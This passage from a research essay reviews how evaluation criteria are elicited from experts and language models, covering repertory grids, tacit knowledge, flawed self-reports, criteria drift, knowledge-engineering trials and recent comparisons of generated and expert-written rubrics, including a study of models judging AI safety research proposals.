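The researchers also sorted the criteria from 50 original and 50 rewritten prompts by hand. The share that checked a specific fact fell from 66.6% to 37.7%, and the share that tested a chain of reasoning rose from 5.9% to 24.6%. The same rubric writer produced both sets, so the change came from the prompts and the answers they led to. This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of material affects the kind of criteria produced, as grid users had said about the choice of elements. It doesn't show that the new criteria are closer to what an expert would want.

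More varied answers may be harder to score. *QUBRIC* sampled four answers to each prompt and ranked the prompts by how little the answers overlapped. Judge models disagreed on 17.6% of their decisions for the quarter of prompts with the most varied answers, and on 12.1% for the quarter with the least varied. The correlation between variety and disagreement was weak, at about 0.10. The comparison also measured only how reliably judges applied criteria, not which criteria the variety had helped to find.

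*QUBRIC* draws its strong answers from four models by different developers and gives priority to prompts on which they disagree. This is a sensible way to find differences, but a mistake that all four make looks like agreement, so the prompts that would reveal it get low priority. The models in the experiment also weren't fully independent. Qwen3-235B was one of the four, and it also wrote the rubrics and judged the answers during training. The policy model was an older Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the generated criteria and the judgements may be correlated. Finding a fault that all of these models share would require an example from outside, such as an answer that a physician wrote or corrected.

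## What experts can put into words

Comparing well-chosen examples presents the expert with a difference, but the expert still has to notice and describe it. How much the comparison helps depends on why the expert hasn't already stated the criterion. The table gives three possible reasons, with an editor as the expert.

| Why the criterion is missing | Example | What a comparison can add |
|---|---|---|
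| Nobody asked | The editor always checks who paid for a study, and would say so | Not much, since a direct question would do |
| It comes to mind only with a case | On seeing a summary that promises more than the report delivers, the editor remembers a rule against it | A great deal, if the examples include such a summary |
| The expert can't state it | The editor distrusts a report but can't say why | More examples of the difference, but perhaps no wording |

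The physician who mentioned the "blue finger" only after completing a grid seems to have needed a case to recall it. Comparison should be most useful for criteria like that. But an interviewer can't easily tell the three situations apart, because experts who can't state their real reasons often give others.

### Tacit knowledge

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, a witness can recognise a face among a thousand but usually can't say how. Polanyi noted that the police had partly solved this problem by showing witnesses a large collection of noses, mouths and other features and letting them pick the closest ones. Witnesses could communicate much more this way than by describing the face, but they still couldn't explain how they matched a remembered nose to a picture.

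The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge by why it stays unstated. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they keep it secret or don't realise that the listener lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but nobody learns to ride by reading the explanation. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how cyclists and drivers give way to each other in a particular city, belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part.

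Interviews help most with relational knowledge, which covers the first two rows of the table. Somatic knowledge matters more to a surgeon than to an editor. Much of an editor's skill is probably collective, such as a sense of which claims readers in a field will accept without a source. Comparing reports may help the editor state such a convention, but the statement will go out of date when the convention changes.

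### Mistaken reasons

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

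Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who elicits criteria. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said that these features had made them like the teacher less, when in fact disliking him had made them find the features irritating. An editor who dislikes a report's conclusion could likewise find its style muddled, and then sincerely give "clear – muddled" as the reason for rejecting it.

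Nisbett and Bellows also had people read a job applicant's file. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Their reports correlated with the facts' actual effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but at −0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. People who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such facts would affect them, were about as accurate as the readers on all four judgements.

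Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements using shared theories about which influences are plausible. If experts do this too, the criteria they state may be the ones their profession approves of, which a well-read novice could also list. The geologist's two rules about rocks would fit this account.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. They acknowledged that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review of earlier research as selective, and argues that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain the results of their own studies. It also argues that the similarity between participants' and outsiders' explanations doesn't show that participants were guessing, because an outsider may guess a reason that the participant knows. Critics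 who reanalysed the job-applicant study found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues called the original article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but said no research programme was continuing its work. In an earlier experiment, Johansson and Hall had shown people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

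These experiments show that sincere reasons can be wrong, but not how often experts give wrong reasons for their judgments of work they know well. The stockings were identical, so any difference in quality that people named had to be imaginary. But reports do differ, and an editor has usually had to defend decisions about them.

### When people can report their reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave a more useful account of when to trust what people say. They argued that people can report information they attended to, if they still remember it or a good cue brings it back. When asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer. The stocking shoppers had probably never thought about position, so they had no memory of it to report.

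In one study that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, a boy played a wheel of fortune game in which patterns signalled whether he would win. He learned to predict the result correctly but said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that didn't match the patterns. A grid interviewer who insists on a construct from every triad risks getting an inaccurate description too, so the interviewer should accept "I don't know" as an answer.

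Their account supports comparing examples, because the examples are cues. It also supports asking about particular cases soon after the expert has judged them. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" can prompt people to construct a theory about themselves.

Even an honest and accurate report may leave something out. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Wilson in which people learned a concept, wrote down their rule in about eight words and sorted some test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using their written rules. Their new sorts were closer to those of strangers using the same rules than to their own original sorts. They had evidently known more than they wrote down, although the differences were small. In a 1932 study by Smoke, 20% to 25% of the descriptions from successful learners were defective, usually because they were too broad. Yet learners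 who couldn't describe the concept could almost always draw two correct examples of it. This is a good reason to store examples alongside a criterion.

Practice may make an expert's reasons harder to report. According to Ericsson and Simon, processes become automatic with repetition and leave fewer intermediate steps in memory. They cite an experiment by Dean and Martin in which many people learned word pairs using a linking word from earlier lists. People who practised for ten extra rounds reported fewer of these links.

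Nicholson describes a stronger view, that experts can't access the rules behind their practised skill at all. They can still retrieve facts about their field, and Nicholson thinks these are generally enough to build an accurate expert system if the software can turn them into rules. That seems reasonable for identifying rocks but less convincing for judging essays, where the editor may never have learned the relevant facts as explicit statements.

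### Distinctions that the interview creates

Kelly assumed that an interview brings out constructs a person already has. Yorke was less sure, because both Yorke and Olson had heard people say things like "I hadn't thought of it that way before" during interviews. Yorke thought a grid was unlikely to create a completely new construct, since the person would have to reorganise part of their thinking. But a triad could easily prompt someone to apply an old construct to something new. For example, an editor who often describes people as generous or mean might describe a report's treatment of rival studies that way for the first time, because they saw no other difference between the reports in a triad.

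This is a fault if the aim is to record how the editor has been judging reports, but it may be an advantage if the aim is to judge future reports well. An editor who notices for the first time that a report treats its rivals unfairly may have found an excellent criterion. Yorke mentions that Tully used grids with social workers to heighten their awareness, and some of the science teachers in Yorke's own study said the interview made them think about their work in new ways.

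The defence is sound as long as the editor still accepts the criterion later, including when it counts against a report they like. If the criterion is new, the interviewer should also record that. One way to check is to ask the editor for an earlier report they rejected for this reason. If there isn't one, past decisions aren't a fair test of the criterion, and it shouldn't be presented as an explanation of them.

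A researcher can also misunderstand the words an expert uses for a construct. One of Yorke's science teachers said that two activities "encourage interest" and gave "drollness" as the contrast. Yorke thought she meant dry humour, but she meant making science seem like a series of mechanical exercises. Yorke found this out only because the word was odd enough to prompt a question, and wondered how many ordinary labels go unquestioned even though the two people mean different things by them.

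Kelly thought his most precarious assumption was that the interviewer would understand the person's words. Yorke's remedy is to treat the conversation as part of the evidence, since people often explain at length what they then shorten to a word or two. Grid programs that keep only labels and ratings lose that explanation.

### Standards that change during grading

Experts may also change their criteria while applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift". They watched nine people who build software with language models use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. The participants judged how well GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets.

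Five of the nine participants showed drift in their criteria, wanting to add new ones when they saw a new kind of mistake and reinterpreting existing ones. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade answers but have to grade answers to find their criteria.

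One participant twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think the answer was bad. Grades like these would mislead a model inferring the person's standards from them. But eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that EvalGen's suggestions matched what they wanted. People may recognise a criterion more easily than they can produce one, although a suggestion can also give someone an idea they didn't already have.

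The participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. All of them wanted to exclude hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to ignore Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both a check for the hash sign, which was right only for the second participant.

A study of nine people doing one simple task can't show how common drift is, but the age of the model matters little because the finding is about the people. *Who's Keeping Score?* (August 2026) starts from the same finding. Its scoring tool, Attune, looks for criteria that are shared by outputs with the same score and distinguish them from outputs with other scores. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes an automated version, in which comparing new answers during training adds criteria as new weaknesses appear.

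A larger study suggests that some apparent drift may be inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They weren't told that one idea appeared in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were only moderately consistent (reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect), and a researcher's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points to clearly show a change of mind. The importance of each criterion to the overall ratings stayed stable.

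This doesn't contradict Shankar and colleagues, because Zhang, Wang and Chen supplied the same eight criteria both times, so the researchers couldn't add any. But the study shows that people may apply a criterion inconsistently even when its wording stays the same. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.60 for originality and only 0.28 for clarity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

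### Guessing someone else's reasons

Contrastive rubric generation adds a step, because a language model has to guess the reasons for somebody else's choice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous.

Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could predict the reasons participants would give, including the mistaken ones. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human explanation and can probably do this too. A model that has learned the same theories would be good at producing the reasons an expert would give, but no better than the expert where those reasons are wrong. It would be least reliable for experts with unusual standards, who are the most worth asking.

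Guessed reasons can still be useful. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, started with human ratings that had no explanations. They had a model reason its way to a rating 16 times for each item, and kept the first line of reasoning that reached the human rating. A language model then used this reasoning to write more detailed rating guidelines. The new guidelines raised four judge models' average agreement with people from 0.316 to 0.361 on Kendall's tau, which measures agreement about rank order and has a maximum of 1.

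Like the consistency filter in OpenRubrics, this procedure checks the verdict but not the reasons for it. The check is also lenient because it allows 16 attempts. A model that picked ratings at random on a five-point scale would match the human rating at least once 97% of the time. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not test whether the reasons were the raters' actual reasons, which they say would be difficult without a record of what the raters thought.

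They also tried showing the model the human rating first and asking it to explain the rating, which is closer to what OpenRubrics does. Over three tasks, average agreement was 0.274 with the original guidelines, 0.293 with guidelines from these explanations, and 0.313 with guidelines from reasoning that reached the human rating without seeing it. Three tasks are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that knowing the answer in advance makes it easier to invent a reason.

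Experts' comments would remove some of the guesswork. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses a rubric to predict the comments an expert would write on a text, then compares them with the real comments. It adds missing criteria and revises those that are redundant or too broad. Experts can still be wrong about why a sentence seems bad, but a margin comment is about a particular case and is written around the time the expert noticed the problem, as Ericsson and Simon recommend.

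### Can a judge model work out what a label means?

Defenders of automated rubrics can reasonably reply that vague labels are less of a problem than they were for expert systems. A rule in MYCIN worked only if it used terms the program could test, but a judge model can already interpret words like "clear" or "tactful" roughly as people do. It may even have absorbed some of a profession's collective tacit knowledge from its writing, which Collins doubted that machines could do. If so, a few words from an expert might be enough for the model to apply a criterion as the expert would.

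This works only if the expert uses the words in the usual way. Yorke had both poles of the teacher's construct and years of experience with grids, but still began with the usual meaning of "drollness". Background knowledge caused this mistake, and a judge model would probably make it too, without asking what the teacher meant.

Judge models may also rely on their background knowledge so heavily that the criterion hardly matters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers, and the judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, so current judges may do much better. Some of the unchanged verdicts might also be correct. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an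 incorrect dose".

A judge can also interpret the same criterion differently from one use to the next. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use the term "rubric execution drift" for changes in how a rubric is interpreted when its wording, the order of its criteria, the output format or the judge model changes. Their system, RULERS, tries to prevent this by having a language model turn the rubric into a checklist once, then using that checklist for every text. The checklist has 20 items, each worth 0, 1 or 2. The judge has to support its decisions with quotations, which the system checks where it can. A final step adjusts the scores to match how people used the scale on 200 examples.

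Using one fixed interpretation of the rubric seems to help a little. When the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to interpret the original rubric each time, its agreement with human scores fell on all four datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on argumentative essays and from 0.40 to 0.34 on summaries. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, though it is encouraging that all four were in the same direction.

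A fixed interpretation isn't necessarily the right one. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o generate the checklist for summaries three times. The three main qualities were the same each time, but the number of items that required a quoted sentence varied widely, averaging about 12 with a standard deviation of about 7. RULERS would apply any of these checklists consistently. The researchers acknowledge that a vague or incomplete rubric may lead to a vague or incomplete checklist.

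Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the defenders' reply using recent models as judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The five judges still disagreed considerably when they used the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.58 on news summaries and 0.38 on medical conversations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Han and Kim then found the criteria on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them more clearly, without seeing any human ratings.

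On the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.07. Rewriting the same number of other criteria produced almost no gain, so the choice of criteria mattered. But the judges agreed with the human experts no more than before. On the medical conversations and a set of chat dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

This is probably because Claude could make the wording more precise but couldn't know which meaning the human raters had in mind. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, whose rewritten guidelines drew on human ratings, did improve agreement with people. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that clarifying a vague criterion requires information from the people whose standard it is meant to express. Yorke got that information about the teacher's "drollness" by asking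 one question.

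## How much elicitation recovers from experts, novices and models

An expert who answers every question honestly can still leave out most of what they know. Measuring how much they left out requires a list of everything they should have mentioned, and nobody has such a list for most kinds of expertise. University subjects are an exception because lecturers can write down what their students should know.

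### The Nottingham trials

Researchers at the University of Nottingham and their partners took advantage of this in a series of trials of knowledge engineers' techniques in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews how well the trial designs worked. Shadbolt had helped run many of the trials.

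The main studies compared four techniques: structured interviews, protocol analysis, card sorts and laddered grids. In a structured interview, the engineer works through prepared questions. In protocol analysis, the expert thinks aloud while solving a problem and the engineer studies the transcript. A laddered grid applies laddering to a hierarchy of concepts, for example from "igneous rock" down to "granite" and then to the features that distinguish granite. None of the four was a full repertory grid interview.

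One trial of knowledge elicitation techniques used 32 geology students, and another used 32 final-year geography students, who worked on glacial features. Each participant did either an interview or protocol analysis, followed by either a card sort or laddering. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) then compared the techniques using real experts, eight on flint tools and eight on pottery.

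An individual geology student covered only about 30% of the reference standard, but the 32 students together covered it well. The geography trial partly confirmed this. Students who thought aloud while identifying specimens made very few mistakes, so ignorance doesn't explain the missing 70%. They evidently relied on a lot of knowledge that they never put into words.

If every student had an independent 30% chance of mentioning each item, three students would together cover 66% of the standard and eight would cover 94%. Real coverage would probably grow more slowly, because students on the same course tend to mention the same obvious items and omit the same subtle ones. A second or third person would still add a lot.

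It is uncertain whether the 30% applies to experts. The flint and pottery specialists had no teachers to mark their answers, so their trials have no equivalent figure. Chi, Glaser and Rees found in 1982 that undergraduates and advanced doctoral students solved physics problems differently. The Nottingham group replied that its students had learned the relevant skills early in their degrees and had built on them many times. That is a fair defence of the students' competence, but it doesn't show that the percentage would hold for experts. If practice makes reasons harder to report, as Ericsson and Simon thought, a specialist with twenty years' experience could well state less than a student who has just revised for an exam.

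Protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four techniques, despite being commonly used. It eventually captured a lot of knowledge, some of it hard to get any other way. Card sorts and laddering did well, and they tended to bring out knowledge that interviews and protocol analysis had missed. This is a better reason to use them than their speed, because an engineer with a second hour would gain more from switching techniques than from continuing with the first.

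Laddering also worked well for tasks other than classifying things by appearance. In a study of 32 final-year medical students, Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues (*Laddering*, 1994) found it the most productive of four techniques for medical diagnosis. In a separate experiment on metal corrosion, eight experts produced no more when they repeated the laddering session or saw their answers written out as rules.

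### What the trials counted

To compare techniques, the Nottingham group rewrote each transcript as rules in simple English, such as "IF the grains are large AND the rock is pale THEN it is granite". They then counted the conditions. That rule has an IF clause and an AND clause, so it counts as two. Efficiency was the number of clauses for each minute of work:

gain per minute = clauses / (session minutes + coding minutes)

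Coding, the work of turning what the expert said into rules, greatly affects how many clauses a method yields per minute. Suppose a 40-minute interview yields 120 clauses but takes 120 minutes to transcribe and code, while a 30-minute card sort yields 60 clauses and takes 10 minutes to code. Counting all of that time, the interview scores 0.75 clauses per minute and the card sort scores 1.5, although the interview produced twice as many clauses. If a language model cut the interview's transcription and coding to 10 minutes, the interview would score 2.4. Protocol analysis may therefore have scored poorly partly because typing and coding took so long in the 1980s.

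The measure also leaves out the time the engineer spent finding an expert, learning about the subject and preparing materials. It depends on the format used to store the knowledge, too. Shadbolt and colleagues point out that the same session might have scored very differently if the group had used linked descriptions of objects instead of rules.

A more basic problem is that a clause counts whether or not it is true, important or already covered by another. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) checked the rules with the expert. They wanted to build an expert system that would choose lights for industrial inspection, and they tried an interview, a card sort and a form of "twenty questions", in which they inferred rules from the information the expert asked for. The card sort gave fewer rules than the other two, but the expert accepted about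 the same proportion from each technique. A smaller share of the "twenty questions" rules could go into the finished system, so a high count didn't guarantee usable knowledge.

The expert trials were also small. Burton and colleagues found that showing experts their rules affected how many they produced, but a later trial with three times as many experts (24) found no effect. Some patterns differed between flints and pottery. Introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules. The 30% figure and the weakness of protocol analysis both appeared in more than one trial, so they are better supported than most of the other results.

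In *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues (1992) had people sort real items, cards or labels on a screen, and found no significant differences in the kinds of knowledge the three formats produced. They could recruit 75 people because the subject was fruit, on which everyone is an expert. The result supports replacing the interviewer with a program, as ETS and KITTEN did, but it doesn't extend to contrastive rubric generation, which replaces the person who answers.

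### Grids against direct listing

Nicholson tested the repertory grid against a simpler method, asking people directly for the attributes that distinguish a set of things. Both methods ran in one program, with the same screens and keys, so that differences in software wouldn't affect the result. The set was a package of eight everyday objects, such as coins and a paper clip.

The grid sessions used the usual triads and ratings. In the other sessions, people listed attributes and possible values in any order, then described examples of each object. The program turned either set of answers into rules by repeatedly choosing the attribute that best separated the remaining objects.

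To test the rules, the program generated descriptions by combining attribute values at random. The participant named the object each description fitted, and the program checked whether the rules gave the same name. Of 32 volunteers, 22 completed both methods, usually more than a week apart, and the order varied between people.

| | Repertory grid | Direct listing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rules | 72% | 77% |
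| Minutes naming constructs or attributes | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Minutes giving ratings or examples | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Minutes naming the test cases | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Total minutes, both orders | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Total minutes when used first | 36.7 | 35.6 |
| Total minutes when used second | 35.5 | 26.7 |

Nicholson concluded that the grid took more effort than listing and that the two methods were equally accurate, but the experiment had too few participants to establish equal accuracy. The 5-point difference in favour of listing could easily be chance, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in the grid's favour to 18 points in favour of listing, so the grid could have been considerably less accurate.

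Almost all of the extra effort came from the second sessions. In the first sessions, the grid took only about a minute longer than listing. People who had already done a grid then listed attributes quickly. People who had already listed attributes completed the grid slightly faster overall than those who started with it, but they took longer to name constructs (12.8 minutes against 10.5). Nicholson suggested that they missed the freedom of listing, and that a grid might be a good way to prepare someone for another technique.

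The program caused some of the grid's trouble. It kept presenting similar triads until every object was distinguishable, without explaining which distinction was still missing. Someone who had separated the paper clip from the two coins might not realise that they now had to give a difference between the coins. A human interviewer would just ask about the coins. Nicholson proposed adding a "why" button that would explain what was missing.

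The grid also produced more attributes, and many negative ones, such as "non-metallic". These made test descriptions awkward to read, especially when the answer was "no". Since the descriptions were random, some fitted no real object. The lowest individual accuracy was 9.4%, and Nicholson thought that some people had misunderstood how to choose a name. A test with real objects would have been fairer to both methods, although there is no obvious reason why the random descriptions would have favoured either.

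More importantly, anyone can say how a coin differs from a paper clip. Triads were meant to bring out distinctions that a direct question misses, like the physician's "blue finger". Nicholson's experiment is good evidence against using a grid when people can easily describe what they know, but it barely tests whether triads bring out those missed distinctions. Testing that would require experts who regularly omit something important, and a way of knowing what they had omitted.

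### People who know nothing about the subject

Burton and colleagues also tried knowledge elicitation with people who knew nothing about the subject. These people built plausible knowledge bases using only common sense.

For example, someone who had never studied Stone Age tools could still guess that a flint with a long thin edge was for cutting and one with a point was for piercing. Both rules sound like something an archaeologist might say and may even be true, and each would add to the number of clauses.

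So an elicitation session can look successful without recovering any expertise. The hundreds of prototypes that people built with ETS are hard to interpret because nobody compared them with what a newcomer would have produced in the same hour. PUFF is better evidence of recovered expertise, because people guessing about lung function would be very unlikely to match the physiologist's diagnoses as well as it did.

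Comparing experts' criteria with novices' would also be a useful control. If a physician's rubric consists of "is accurate", "is easy to understand" and "recommends seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse", a layperson could have written it. The physician may sincerely use all three criteria, but the interview has not revealed what makes their judgement better than a layperson's.

### Rubrics written by models and by experts

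Language models have read far more than the Nottingham novices knew, so the comparison isn't exact. A model is more like a student who has read the textbooks but never seen a patient. The same suspicion still applies, because a model can write a plausible rubric for almost any task in seconds and would produce more clauses per minute than any human expert.

We can't tell from the older trials how good such rubrics are, because most of their tasks were identification, classification or diagnosis. Whether a rock is granite has a right answer, and a course teaches how to tell. Criteria for judging quality could be easier to elicit, since a few general ones may account for much of the judgment, or harder, because an editor may never have learned them in words. Yorke's science teachers, whose work has no such right answers, are not an encouraging example, since they rarely mentioned control of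 the class.

Researchers have recently begun to compare generated rubrics with expert-written ones. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected the difficult preference pairs that Sun and colleagues later used, and had experts write criteria for each prompt. Even the best models did much worse with their own criteria than with the experts'. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, replacing the generated rubrics with the human ones raised the accuracy of leading models by 27% on average.

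The experts derived their criteria from the instructions alone, without comparing answers as contrastive methods have a model do. Their advantage therefore seems to have come from understanding what the person asking wanted. The survey reports that generated rubrics favour surface features such as format and length, and neglect unstated requirements, such as the feasibility of a plan or the safety of an answer. It adds that a poor rubric can be worse than none, as apparently happened when rubrics lowered Gemini's score on ordinary chat questions.

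Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose misleading pairs, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers. The survey also says that giving models more computation when they judge can't close the gap. That may be true, but Sun and colleagues nearly closed it by fitting a bank of criteria to preference pairs. The models seem to have lacked information about what people wanted, and preference labels supplied much of it.

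*RubricRAG* (2026) compares the text of generated and human-written rubrics on three sets of questions. Rubrics that a model wrote without examples shared little wording with the human ones and were only moderately similar in meaning, as judged by a language model. The generated rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model a few human rubrics helped modestly, and showing it rubrics for similar questions helped more. Versions that reasoned before writing did worse than versions that didn't.

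Shared wording is a poor measure of how well a generated rubric matches an expert one, because similar criteria such as "mentions when to call an ambulance" and "states the signs of an emergency" have almost no words in common. Retrieval could also improve the score by teaching the model the physicians' style. *Rubricon* (2026) uses a more meaningful test. It scores the same answers with both rubrics and checks whether they rank the answers similarly. Its four benchmarks include HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with weighted criteria from physicians.

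That test can also fail to detect a missing criterion when few answers violate it. If one answer in fifty omits a warning about pregnancy, a rubric without that criterion can still rank the answers almost exactly as the physician's rubric does. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways a generated rubric can fail on a particular answer. The rubric may leave out an essential criterion, so that a factual error goes unchecked, or include the criterion but state it too vaguely, so that a wrong answer passes.

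All these comparisons treat the expert's rubric as the standard, which is questionable if experts state only a fraction of what they know. A physician who writes a rubric in one sitting may also leave out a good deal. *Rubricon* reviewed many expert-written rubrics before choosing its benchmarks and left many datasets out, so it evidently didn't assume that an expert's rubric would be good. A similarity score penalises a model for proposing any criterion that isn't in the physician's rubric, whether the criterion is irrelevant or something the physician forgot. It would be better to show the extra criteria to the physician.

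### Judging research proposals

A model that fails to write an expert's criteria could still share the expert's judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for AI safety research, meaning work on reducing the risks from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

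Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They saw three proposals at a time, as in a triad, but gave scores and comments instead of saying how two were alike. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't been in that discussion. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

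| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, one researcher's preference was almost no help in predicting another's, even after discussion. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strongly confident judgements after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Of the disagreements, 17% came from somebody misreading the proposal, 23% from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different importance to things like novelty and tractability.

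The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. On these clearer cases, other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Models favoured it between about 41% and 60% of the time, and only the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, did better than chance, by a narrow margin.

The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but it comes from only 92 pairs, which reuse the same 50 proposals. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

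Stated criteria also helped Fable 5. It scored 60% with the scoring guide the researchers had used and 46%, no better than guessing, without it. Examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed effects. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rose from 59% with the guide alone to 66% with examples added, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. In explaining their choices, models given examples often relied on crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. An engineer who gives a model an expert's past decisions, hoping it will work out the expert's standard, might get a similar shortcut instead.

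The guide didn't always change how the models judged. The researchers and the models both read its instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. When comparing two answers to the same question, the models still gave this as a main reason in 42% of their explanations. Removing the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

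Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, but its score was still within the range that guessing could produce. A model that reliably scored below 50% would be preferring the proposals that researchers reject. The lowest score in the test doesn't show this, because with 92 pairs, guessing could plausibly produce scores down to about 40%.

Poor general ability doesn't explain these scores. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to match human experts' results. The models designed experiments, saw the outcomes and decided what to try next, while a separate program wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, at roughly a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. A model that chose a bad experiment soon saw a disappointing result and could try something else. In *TASTE*,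 neither the models nor the researchers whose preferences they had to match ever found out how a proposal would have turned out.

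## Weighting criteria and adding them up

About a fifth of the disagreements between the researchers in *TASTE* came from how much importance they gave to things like novelty and tractability. A list of criteria doesn't settle this, but anyone who wants a single score has to. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the answer's score on the first criterion and *w*₁ is that criterion's weight. In the invented rubric for answers to patients, the weights were 5, 3 and 2, and each *s* was 1 if the answer met the criterion and 0 if it didn't.

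The formula assumes that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another, and that a point on a criterion is worth the same in every answer. Both assumptions had already caused trouble for people working with grids.

### Preferences and hard limits

The rules that ETS wrote had certainty factors instead of weights. When two rules with certainty factors *x* and *y* support the same conclusion, MYCIN's method combines them as

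*x* + *y* × (1 − *x*)

Two rules with certainty factors of 0.8 combine to give 0.96, and the total never exceeds 1. The builders of ETS had no theory of how strong a rule each rating in the grid should produce, so they set the certainty factors by trial and error.

Suppose a city with the best possible rating on a trait gets a rule of strength 0.8 in its favour, and a traveller asks the London adviser's program for somewhere near, warm and cheap. In the original four-city grid, Bangkok has the best rating for both warmth and cheapness, so it scores 0.96. Paris has the best rating only for nearness, so it scores 0.8. Bangkok is a reasonable suggestion for someone who would like a short flight but doesn't need one. But a traveller whose doctor has forbidden flights of more than five hours would get the same ranking, with Bangkok first. A stronger rule for nearness could put Paris first, but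 only until Bangkok matched another of the traveller's wishes.

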